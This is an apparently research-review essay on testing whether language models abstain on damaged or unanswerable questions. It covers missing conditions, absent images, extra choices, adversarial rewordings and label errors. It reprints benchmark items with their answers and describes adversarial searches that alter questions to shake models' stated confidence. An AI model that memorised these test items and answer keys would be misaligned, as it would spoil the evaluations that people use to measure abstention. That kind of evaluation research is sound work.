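The remaining numbers must add up to a whole number, so their count must be a multiple of 17. The average of a list from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2, and erasing one number barely changes it, so n must be close to 70. The only multiple of 17 that fits is 68, so the list ran from 1 to 69. Those 69 numbers add up to 2,415. The 68 that remain add up to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the person erased 7.

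The damaged version leaves out the fact that the list starts with 1. Four different lists now fit.

| List on the blackboard | Numbers left after erasing | Their sum | Number erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 68 | 2,408 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 51 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 34 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 17 | 602 | 37 |

All four possibilities give an average of 602/17, and the problem gives no reason to choose one over the others. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model with SUM in its training correctly replied "I don't know", but its reasoning referred to infinitely many possibilities rather than four. A tester who scores only the final reply would miss this mistake.

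Memorization can still affect the results, because the original problems come from published competitions. A model that has memorized the blackboard problem might answer 7 without detecting that the starting number is missing. That would be a failure to read the question, which is a different error from inventing a missing condition.

Song and colleagues let o3-mini choose the change that best suited each problem, or leave the problem alone, to avoid obvious giveaways such as a clock showing 25:15. Two of them reviewed a random sample and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes correct, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem solvable or broke it in an obvious way. At o3-mini's error rate, about one in eight training problems is mislabelled. The test set contains only problems that people verified.

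Impossible conditions are the most debatable of the five changes. In the polynomial example, a reader could take 3n − 1 for a misprint, correct it and solve the intended problem. Many teachers would approve, and a user who had mistyped the problem would probably be grateful. But the benchmark counts any answer as a failure. When a number is deleted, there is usually no obvious correction.

### How reasoning models respond

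Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which should help them notice missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave SUM problems to five small open reasoning models and told them to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The researchers also used UMWP, a set of simpler word problems that people had labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The table shows how often each model abstained on the unanswerable problems.

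| Model | SUM | UMWP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 30.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 47.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 82.3% |

The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information. In a problem about the cost of buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model added a $9.99 shipping charge that the problem never mentioned and used it to calculate an answer. At other times the models kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it, and a model repeatedly returned to the missing definition without abstaining or answering.

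Models more often ran out of space before finishing than invented an answer, at least among those for which Liu and colleagues give a breakdown. R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented an answer to 27.8% of the damaged SUM problems and never finished on 55.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 16.6% and 36.3%. A test that counted only wrong answers would miss most of these failures. Decision risk assumes that a model either answers or abstains, so testers need a separate category for unfinished responses.

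Liu and colleagues argue that the models often detect the flaw but fail to act on it. They interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could then abstain correctly. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, although the question itself reveals that something is wrong.

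The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish damaged from original problems using the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy was above 80% for most of the models. This may not reflect hidden knowledge, because by then a model may already have written that a value is missing, and the classifier could be detecting that statement.

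The classifier's signal still helped the models abstain. When it indicated a damaged problem, Liu and colleagues inserted a reminder not to make assumptions and prompted the model to finish. R1-Distill-Llama-8B then abstained on 60.9% of the damaged problems, up from 16.9%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1.5 percentage points. These models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models did better within each family, so the much stronger models released since may well do better still. Kim and Jung's results for GPT-5 and competing models suggest that the problem had shrunk in mathematics by the time of those models but had not disappeared.

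### Leaving out the image

The simplest way to damage a question about a picture is to leave out the picture. This also happens by accident, when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment, so the damaged question can be identical to one a real user sends.

OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This suggests that changes in training can greatly reduce the failure.

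*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) later found much higher rates, using 200 questions about images that did not exist. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

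The models invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. Some responses were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall many more named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that it came with one attachment, so the model may have relied on the user's statement, which is a slightly different fault from failing to notice that an image is missing.

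Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how often the models produced mirages. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models did better in their chat apps than through the interfaces programmers use, but mentioning an attachment removed most of this advantage.

This sensitivity may help explain the gap between OpenAI's 9% and the average of more than 60%. The two tests also used different questions and scoring, and OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning, while Asadi and colleagues included models with reasoning turned off or set low. We can therefore infer little from either test's rates about results on the other, or about the models that have since replaced the ones tested.

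### Questions that don't need their image

Models can sometimes answer a question about an image correctly after the image is removed. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known image and video benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Most of the prompts required the models to choose an answer, so the experiment measured how much the questions depend on the images, not whether the models would abstain.

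Chance explains only part of the result. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get half of them right. But on MMMU-Pro, a set of four-choice academic questions, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 (48%) right without images, compared with 76% with images and 25% for random guessing.

The wording of a question can reveal much about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned which answers tend to go with which phrases.

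In risk injection, the tester labels every question whose image has been removed "abstain", but this label is doubtful if the text alone makes one answer very likely. An assistant should still mention that the image is missing, though it might have good grounds for a cautious guess.

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, that a tester could use here. It runs several models on a benchmark without images and discards every question that any of them gets right. With three models, this left 23% to 26% of each of three benchmarks. Many of the discarded questions probably needed their image, since three models guessing independently among four choices would discard 58% of a benchmark.

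The questions left after filtering may also be flawed. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five choices per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images restored, down from 61.5% on the full set. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five choices, so the filter may have left a higher share of questions with misleading wording or wrong answer keys. It would be better to keep only the remaining questions that the model answers correctly when it has the image.

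The filter for questions that can be answered without their image should leave out the image without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Testers who filter by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some of these questions.

### Matching the damage to the task

Missing information and contradictions are the most natural kinds of damage to test in an assistant that answers from documents, because searches often return incomplete or conflicting passages. The tester should either forbid outside knowledge or use facts that the model can't have learned, such as the records of an invented company. Ambiguity is worth testing too, but it takes more checking.

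Deleting a quantity works best for calculations. The tester can prove that the problem can no longer be solved by finding two different answers that fit the remaining facts, as with the blackboard. This method also works for other tasks with fixed rules, such as calculating a tax bill or a drug dose. Deleting the question itself is a much weaker test, for the same reason as No-Question in multiple choice.

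Leaving out the image is useful for testing systems that handle uploads, where images do sometimes go missing. It shows little about how well a model judges the evidence in an image, since one line of code that checks for an attachment would catch every case. A tester could measure that judgment by keeping a chart but cropping out the axis or bar that the question depends on, which is closer to deleting one sentence from a passage.

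## Perturbations that leave the answer in place but make errors likelier

Extra wrong choices, stray text and typos can mislead a model, but they leave the right answer in place. The model should still answer every such question if judged by decision risk, but if judged by composite risk, it should abstain on the ones it would get wrong.

If misleading choices cause a model to miss 50 of 100 questions, a rule that always answers makes 50 composite errors and no decision errors. A rule that abstains on exactly those 50 makes 50 decision errors and no composite errors. The tester therefore has to decide which kind of error the rule should avoid before choosing how to damage the questions.

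Decision risk is suited to testing for excessive caution, as with RefusalBench's low-intensity edits. To test whether a rule can predict the model's own mistakes, composite risk is the better fit, but it takes more work because the tester has to find out which questions each new model gets wrong. Reusing an older model's labels would train a stronger model to withhold answers it now gets right.

### Choice overload

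Shen and Kejriwal ran their choice-overload study on four benchmarks: PIQA, HellaSwag, SocialIQA (social situations) and aNLI (finding the likeliest explanation for two observations). They kept each question's right answer and replaced all the wrong ones with enough new ones to make a list of 5, 10 or 15 choices. The new wrong choices came either from random questions or from the questions most similar to the original question. They then checked by hand that each list had only one right answer. For each list length, they drew 50 questions at random from a benchmark, and repeated the experiment three times.

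On most benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo and RoBERTa, an older model that scores choices, both did better with five random choices than on the original questions. Shen and Kejriwal suggest that a few random options help a model identify the right answer. A simpler explanation is that the new wrong choices were easier to reject. For example, a PIQA question about how to stop earphone cords tangling has two choices, clipping the cord with a hair clip or with a hair tie. Replacing the hair tie with four answers about unrelated tasks makes the question easier, even though the list is longer.

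Five choices from similar questions lowered accuracy in every case except GPT-3.5 on aNLI. Since the lists were the same length, the difference must come from how tempting the wrong choices were. Accuracy fell further as the lists grew, and fell most at 15 choices. Part of this drop occurs because guessing succeeds less often. A random guess is right half the time on an original PIQA question, but less than 7% of the time with 15 choices. The samples were also small. At 80% accuracy, a sample of 150 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

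Shen and Kejriwal then added an external abstention rule trained on questions with mismatched or missing answers. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of benchmark and type of damage. Judged by decision risk, the rule should have answered every question. The best versions answered more than 80% of the questions for RoBERTa and 75% for GPT-3.5. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of the eight versions after seeing the results.

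The rule answered less often as the lists grew and the models made more mistakes. Answering less often is worse by decision risk, but it could be better by composite risk if the rule withheld mostly wrong answers. Versions of the rule trained on SocialIQA let through over 90% of the right answers and held back 40% of the wrong ones on average. If a model got 60 of 100 questions right, such a rule would let through about 54 of the right answers and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, which would lower the error rate among the answers given from 40% to 31%.

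Longer lists of choices also change how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave models up to 60 possible answers to simple factual questions. Accuracy and confidence both fell as the list grew, but at different rates. Models with under a billion parameters that write text one token at a time lost confidence faster than accuracy, so they became less overconfident. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell faster than its confidence at first, so its confidence became less reliable. A confidence threshold tuned on four-choice questions may therefore work badly on questions with 15 choices.

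Averages can also hide opposite effects on different questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) compares models with and without plausible wrong answers added to each question, and separately counts the questions where the added answers helped and those where they did harm. A tester using composite risk needs this breakdown because the correct treatment of each question depends on how the added answers affected it.

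### Irrelevant text, typos and rewordings

Irrelevant text may do little harm when a model answers a question consistently. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B each question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, eight times. They took the questions on which all eight answers agreed, added irrelevant documents and asked again. Among the questions the model had got wrong, the majority answer changed only 1% of the time. The result is weak evidence about questions on which the model's answers vary, or about added text that is close to the subject, such as the opening hours of nine other branches in a question about one library branch.

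Typos and word changes can do much more damage when someone chooses them for that purpose. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer. A program then tried many altered versions of each question to find one that lowered the stated confidence. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

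One version of the program replaced, swapped or removed words. It lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points. It also changed the answer on 42% of the questions the models had originally answered correctly. The effect on answers was sometimes much larger than the effect on confidence. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, typos changed a third of GPT-3.5's right answers. Its average stated confidence fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%, so an abstention rule with a 90% threshold would have detected very little of the change.

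These figures come from a deliberate search for weak points in older models, so users' ordinary typos should matter less. Removing a word can also change a question's meaning, and some of the changed answers may have been reasonable replies to the altered question. Testers who want to damage a question without changing its correct answer have to check for this.

Ordinary changes of wording have a much smaller effect on stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same questions with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence only where the answer stayed the same. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings, so a score of 1 means the confidence did not change. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on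 science questions from SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA.

A model that always stated 95% would get a perfect score on this measure, and the models in the study came close to doing that. When Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to a question, confidence differed between answers with different meanings by only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, after subtracting the variation among equivalent answers. On PopQA, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 61 percentage points on average.

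The true-or-false check that Terven and colleagues used gave larger gaps, 0.18 and 0.25, but was slightly less steady across wordings, at 0.95 and 0.93. It is probably still the better basis for an abstention rule, since such a rule depends on a score that drops when the answer is wrong.

### Abstention methods under adversarial inputs

More elaborate abstention methods don't necessarily work better on misleading questions. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared several methods on 17 datasets using BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. The baseline was to answer whenever the model's highest probability exceeded a threshold.

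One alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model many times with different parts of the network switched off and combines the predictions. Another, label smoothing, changes the training targets to discourage extreme probabilities. The researchers also trained separate models, called calibrators, which use information such as the length of the input and the model's probabilities to predict whether an answer is right.

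The adversarial datasets contained questions that had correct answers but misleading surface features. For example, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing might pair "flights from Oslo to Rome" with "flights from Rome to Oslo", which use the same words in a different order.

Varshney and colleagues scored each method by the area under its risk-coverage curve, in effect its error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. Most of the alternatives beat the baseline slightly on ordinary tests. Dropout, for example, improved the score by an average of 0.28 points on sentence-inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. But every alternative did worse than the baseline on the adversarial tests. Dropout was 1.76 points worse at detecting duplicate sentences, and calibration was 1.27 points worse on the sentence-inference tasks.

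Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's result to the poor accuracy of the individual runs. If most runs make the same mistake, combining them doesn't help. The calibrators had learned from ordinary questions, and the patterns they learned may not have held on the adversarial ones. The differences are small and BERT is far weaker than current models, so the ranking may not hold for newer models. But a tester can include the highest-probability baseline with almost no extra work, and a new method should beat it on misleading questions as well as ordinary ones.

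### Asking the same question in ten ways

Perturbations can also determine when a deployed system abstains. The system rewords the user's question several times, asks the model each version, and abstains if too few of the answers match. The table shows invented results for four questions, each reworded ten times, where the system answers only if at least eight answers match.

| Question | Answers to ten rewordings | Rule | Outcome |
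|---|---|---|---|
| Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | Mercury 9, tin 1 | Answer | Right answer given |
| In which year did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1887 five times, 1889 four times, 1891 once | Abstain | Wrong answer withheld |
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley 7, Percy Shelley 3 | Abstain | Right answer withheld |
| Which city is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | Answer | Wrong answer given |

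Lowering the threshold to seven would recover the answer about *Frankenstein*. Raising it to ten would lose the answer about mercury and still accept Sydney as an answer. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a careless rewording can change the question's meaning.

Agreement is still a useful signal. According to *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Cole and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement across repeated samples generally worked better than the model's own probabilities for deciding when to answer, especially on ambiguous questions. Repeated sampling gives the model the same wording several times and relies on randomness to vary the answers. Rewording the question also varies the input, so it can expose answers that depend on a particular phrase.

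A system can also combine agreement with confidence. *Post-Abstention* (2023) describes a method that averages the model's confidence in each candidate answer across rewordings, picks the candidate with the highest average, and answers only if that average exceeds a threshold. A variant picks the same candidate but compares its highest confidence under any one rewording with the threshold. The system then answers more often, and is presumably more likely to accept a single overconfident reply.

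Kissling and colleagues tested a similar average with five rewordings. Suppose three of the five give the same answer, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Agreement alone is 3/5, or 0.60. The combined score is the sum of the three confidences divided by five, or 0.48. The researchers compared the methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For Qwen3.5-9B, agreement alone had a Brier score of 0.153, hardly better than the 0.155 for confidence from a single wording, while the combined score had 0.095. The experiment used fixed lists of possible answers, which most users' questions don't have.

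### When the wrong answer never changes

The Sydney error is what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, in which the model's standard answer and 15 further samples are all wrong in the same way. No threshold on agreement can catch such an error without also rejecting every right answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how common these errors are in medicine by sampling eight answers to a single wording of each question. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer all eight times on 746 MedQA questions (59% of the total), and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, it was unanimous 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct when a question is beyond the model's knowledge, where a user most needs the model to abstain.

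Rewording the questions would probably have split some of these unanimous votes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took general-knowledge questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and asked them again with up to 30 rewordings, different instructions and different sampling settings. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors became right answers under at least one condition. Another 36% stayed wrong throughout, with no doubt expressed, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at least once. Using more than about ten rewordings changed few of these classifications.

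The share of errors that rewording catches could be lower or higher than 62%. For a typical correctable error, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma, and 13% with Llama. Eight or nine rewordings out of ten would still give a wrong answer, and if those wrong answers matched, the rule in the table would accept them. But some of the 36% may have been wrong in a different way each time, which the rule would catch. Kim and colleagues classified answers as right, wrong or uncertain, so their figures don't show how many errors an agreement rule would miss.

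When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that stayed wrong without any sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%. An error left this group if the model expressed doubt even once, under any condition. The classification covers only questions the model originally got wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers the instruction would suppress.

Wang and colleagues tried to use opposing evidence to break up a model's unanimous agreement on wrong answers. Their system searched for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, then asked the model eight more times with those documents provided. Across three medical benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. The system also checked whether the model's eight explanations supported one another.

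A rule based on both checks answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. At those rates, across all 746 questions, the rule would withhold about 63 of the 100 wrong answers, along with roughly 270 right ones. This could be acceptable in a hospital that can pass the withheld questions to a doctor, but that is a lot of right answers for a general assistant to withhold.

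Another option is to ask a different model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the disagreement among one model's own samples. This reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by more than 20% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and XSum, a summarization test. A second model can expose a mistake that only the first one makes, but not a falsehood that both have learned.

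## Checking that a damaged question can no longer be answered

Damaging a question doesn't always make it unanswerable. Suppose a tester deletes the Sunday line from the library notice but overlooks a sentence saying that the library closes an hour earlier on Sundays than on Saturdays. A model can still use Saturday's closing time of 5 pm to answer that the library closes at 4 pm on Sundays. Because the tester has labelled the question "abstain", the test counts this correct answer as an error and gives credit to a model that abstained because it missed the sentence.

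Here the answer survived in the rest of the text. It can also survive in the model's memory or in the answer choices.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a tester damages 100 questions and counts only abstention as correct, but 22 of the questions remain answerable. A perfect model answers those 22, abstains on the other 78, and scores 78%. A model that answers only 11 of the 22 and abstains on the rest scores 89%, and a model that always abstains scores 100%. Adding the 100 original questions to the test lowers the score for always abstaining to 50%, but a perfect model still scores only 89%.

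The score also doesn't distinguish the perfect model from one that abstains on all 22 answerable questions and invents answers to 22 of the unanswerable ones. The test marks those abstentions as correct and only the invented answers as wrong, so this model also scores 78%.

Error rates vary a lot between datasets. Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7 answerable questions in a sample of 100 from SQuAD 2.0, while Bedi and colleagues had to drop 32 of their 100 medical questions. Such errors also persist in collections that other researchers rely on. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the labels in AbstentionBench and found SQuAD 2.0 questions that a reader could still answer.

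### Picking the right choice without seeing the question

Language models can often pick the right answer choice without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the choices from three benchmarks, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets about 25%.

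To test whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, the researchers copied the right answer into all four slots of each question, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than chance. They also tried blanking the choices or removing them. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and only barely, so exact memorisation probably explains little of the result.

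Style partly explains how models can pick the right answer without seeing the question. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so the two may read differently. Models can also infer the question from the choices. When the researchers asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing question and then answer it, they found 43 school science questions from the ARC benchmark where the guess made sense with the choices and led to the right one. In 42% of those cases, the guess meant the same as the original question.

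Training on the choices makes the problem much worse. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right choice without seeing the question, then tested it on new items.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice version | 50% | 83% |
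| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro. A tester who only prompts a model will therefore underestimate how much the choices reveal. This matters because risk injection usually involves training a rule on the same benchmark.

Newer models can still often choose the right answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer choices from three benchmarks, and all of the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first raised scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

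The models' written reasoning showed a mixture of methods for choosing an answer. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", this shortcut no longer worked. In other cases, the models inferred the question. Their guess matched the original ARC question 83% of the time when they chose the correct answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. Reasoning text does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed three standard checks.

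### What this means for No-Question

Shen and Kejriwal say that a blank prompt leaves no correct answer "by definition". This is reasonable if the test is about what an assistant should do for a user. Someone who sends four choices and no question has probably made a mistake, and the assistant should ask what they meant.

Labeling these questions "abstain" is less reasonable if the test is whether the model can answer reliably. A model that finds the intended choice on 87% of blanked HellaSwag questions has better grounds for answering than many models have on intact ones. Its confidence scores may also look much the same before and after the question is removed, even though the label changes from "answer" to "abstain". An abstention rule that relies on those scores then has to use something else to separate the two cases, such as the length of the prompt. No-Question can test whether a model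 flags a missing question, but it is a poor way to train a rule for deciding which answers to trust.

Wrong-Question is safer because, although cues in the choices may lead a model to the original question's answer, that answer is normally wrong for the borrowed question, so abstaining is still correct.

No-Right-Answer has a different weakness. The original question may already have more than one right choice. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to look for flaws in 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA, which Shen and Kejriwal used. The checks flagged 18% of HellaSwag questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions for having several correct answers. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but another choice is "does not change". If a tester deletes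 "zero", the question still has a right answer.

These rates are rough because the model judges often disagreed with people about writing flaws. But if the MMLU-Pro figure is about right, applying No-Right-Answer to that benchmark would produce the 78% ceiling in the example above.

The original questions can have wrong labels too. Shen and Kejriwal show a PIQA item whose entire prompt is "fire", with the choices "can melt humans" and "can melt water". This item is counted as answerable, so a model that sensibly declines is marked as making a decision error. Shen and Kejriwal describe checking the choice-overload lists by hand, but mention no similar check of the damaged questions.

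### Answers that survive in memory

For questions that come with a passage, the main problem is that models can answer from memory. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), three models answered questions using retrieved text, and a separate model judged whether the text contained enough information. When the text was judged insufficient, the three models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. The study attributes most of this to facts the models had learned in training, because they also got many of the questions right with no text. In other cases, the text filled a gap in what a model knew. For example, a passage might not name the film in the question, but a model that remembers the cast could use the passage to work out the rest.

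"Abstain" is still the right label for these questions when the instructions forbid outside knowledge, as RefusalBench's do. Otherwise, the right label for the same question can differ between models, depending on what each has memorized.

### TreeCut: cutting a link in a maths problem

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by writing new problems whose structure is known from the start. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) does this with a program that generates stories about food prices. The program structures each problem as a tree. The root connects to an item whose price the problem states, and every other link is a sentence relating the prices of two items. A solver finds an item's price by following the only path from the root to that item.

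In one problem, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than the three eggs. The solver has to find the price of the sandwich. Two burgers cost $28, so three eggs cost $24 and the sandwich costs $11. The problem also gives the price of pies in terms of burgers, but the solver doesn't need it.

To make the problem unanswerable, the program cuts a link on the path between the root and the sandwich. Here it removes the sentence that relates eggs to burgers. All that remains about the sandwich is

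sandwich = 3 × egg − 13,

which is one equation with two unknowns. If an egg costs $6, the sandwich costs $5, and if an egg costs $9, it costs $14. The program only uses whole-dollar prices from 5 to 15, but even a solver who knew this would be left with four possible prices for the sandwich (5, 8, 11 and 14). The label is correct because of how the program built the problem, and nobody has to check it by hand. Memory doesn't help either, since the program can generate new problems without limit.

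Ouyang generated 100 problems for each setting and told six models to say when a problem lacked the necessary conditions. GPT-4o invented an answer to 14% of the cut problems when the path had two links and 61% when it had eight. It solved 84% of the intact eight-link problems, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain most of the failures. o3-mini solved every intact problem but did worst on the shortest cut problems, inventing answers to 42% of them because it tended to assume the missing fact.

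The position of the cut also affected how often GPT-4o invented answers. On eight-link problems, it did so more than 60% of the time when the cut was three to six links from the item asked about, but less than half the time when the cut was nearer to either end. A tester can therefore cut near the middle to make the damage harder to notice without making the label less certain.

All of these models are now old, and the newest ones may find the problems easy. The larger limitation is that the method needs a task with a known structure. It suits prices, schedules and family trees, but existing questions don't come with their structure specified.

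### The Question Damage Score

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried to estimate the same thing for existing problems. They used 53 translation puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. These examples are supposed to be all the solver needs. Deleting one may make some questions impossible to answer, or it may do no harm if other examples contain the same information.

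The Question Damage Score counts how many questions lose a word they need when the tester deletes an example. Let F_ij be 1 if example j contains word i, and 0 otherwise. The sum of F_il over all examples l is then the number of examples that contain word i. For example j, the score is

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need at least one word i with F_ij = 1 and Σ_l F_il = 1.

In practice, a question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer and also somewhere in the examples.

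Consider an invented language with three examples: *mira tolu* (the dog sleeps), *mira kesa* (the dog runs) and *pona kesa* (the bird runs).

| Word | Example 1: *mira tolu* | Example 2: *mira kesa* | Example 3: *pona kesa* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mira* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *tolu* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *kesa* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *pona* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solver is also told that *sivu* means "cat" and must translate "the bird sleeps" (*pona tolu*), "the cat sleeps" (*sivu tolu*) and "the cat runs" (*sivu kesa*). Only example 1 contains *tolu*, which two questions need, so D_Q(1) = 2. Only example 3 contains *pona*, which one question needs, so D_Q(3) = 1. Both words in example 2 appear elsewhere, so D_Q(2) = 0. Majmudar and Filatova delete the example with the highest score, here example 1.

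A puzzle counts as fragile if at least one of its examples has a score above zero, and as robust if none does. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 were fragile and 7 were robust.

The score can be too high or too low. In the invented puzzle, example 2 scores zero, but without it the solver sees only *mira tolu* and *pona kesa*, which share no words. The solver then can't tell whether the noun or the verb comes first and has to guess on all three questions. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that the score leaves out word order and how examples work together.

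The score can also count a question as lost when a solver could still work out the answer from parts of other words. In Permyak, a language of Russia, *purtnis* means "their knife" and *purtəla* means "for the sake of my knife". A solver can learn the stem for "knife" from either one, but the score treats them as unrelated because it compares whole words. Majmudar and Filatova chose whole words because the puzzles cover 52 languages, many without software that can split words into parts. They describe this method as conservative, but when it is used to label questions "abstain", it makes the risky kind of error, marking answerable questions as unanswerable.

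### How three models handled the damaged puzzles

Majmudar and Filatova gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each puzzle in three versions: the original, one with a randomly chosen example deleted, and one with the highest-scoring example deleted. They told the models to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question that couldn't be solved.

The models rarely abstained on the damaged puzzles. They had also declined the original version of some of the puzzles they did abstain on, so the deletion can't have caused those abstentions.

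| Model | Abstentions on 106 damaged puzzles | Abstentions only after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Claude's 21 abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), although random deletions often do no harm. So even the most cautious model was not clearly responding to the damage. The counts include blank outputs. They are also for whole puzzles, so they probably miss cases where a model declined one damaged question and answered the rest, which would have been right on many of these puzzles.

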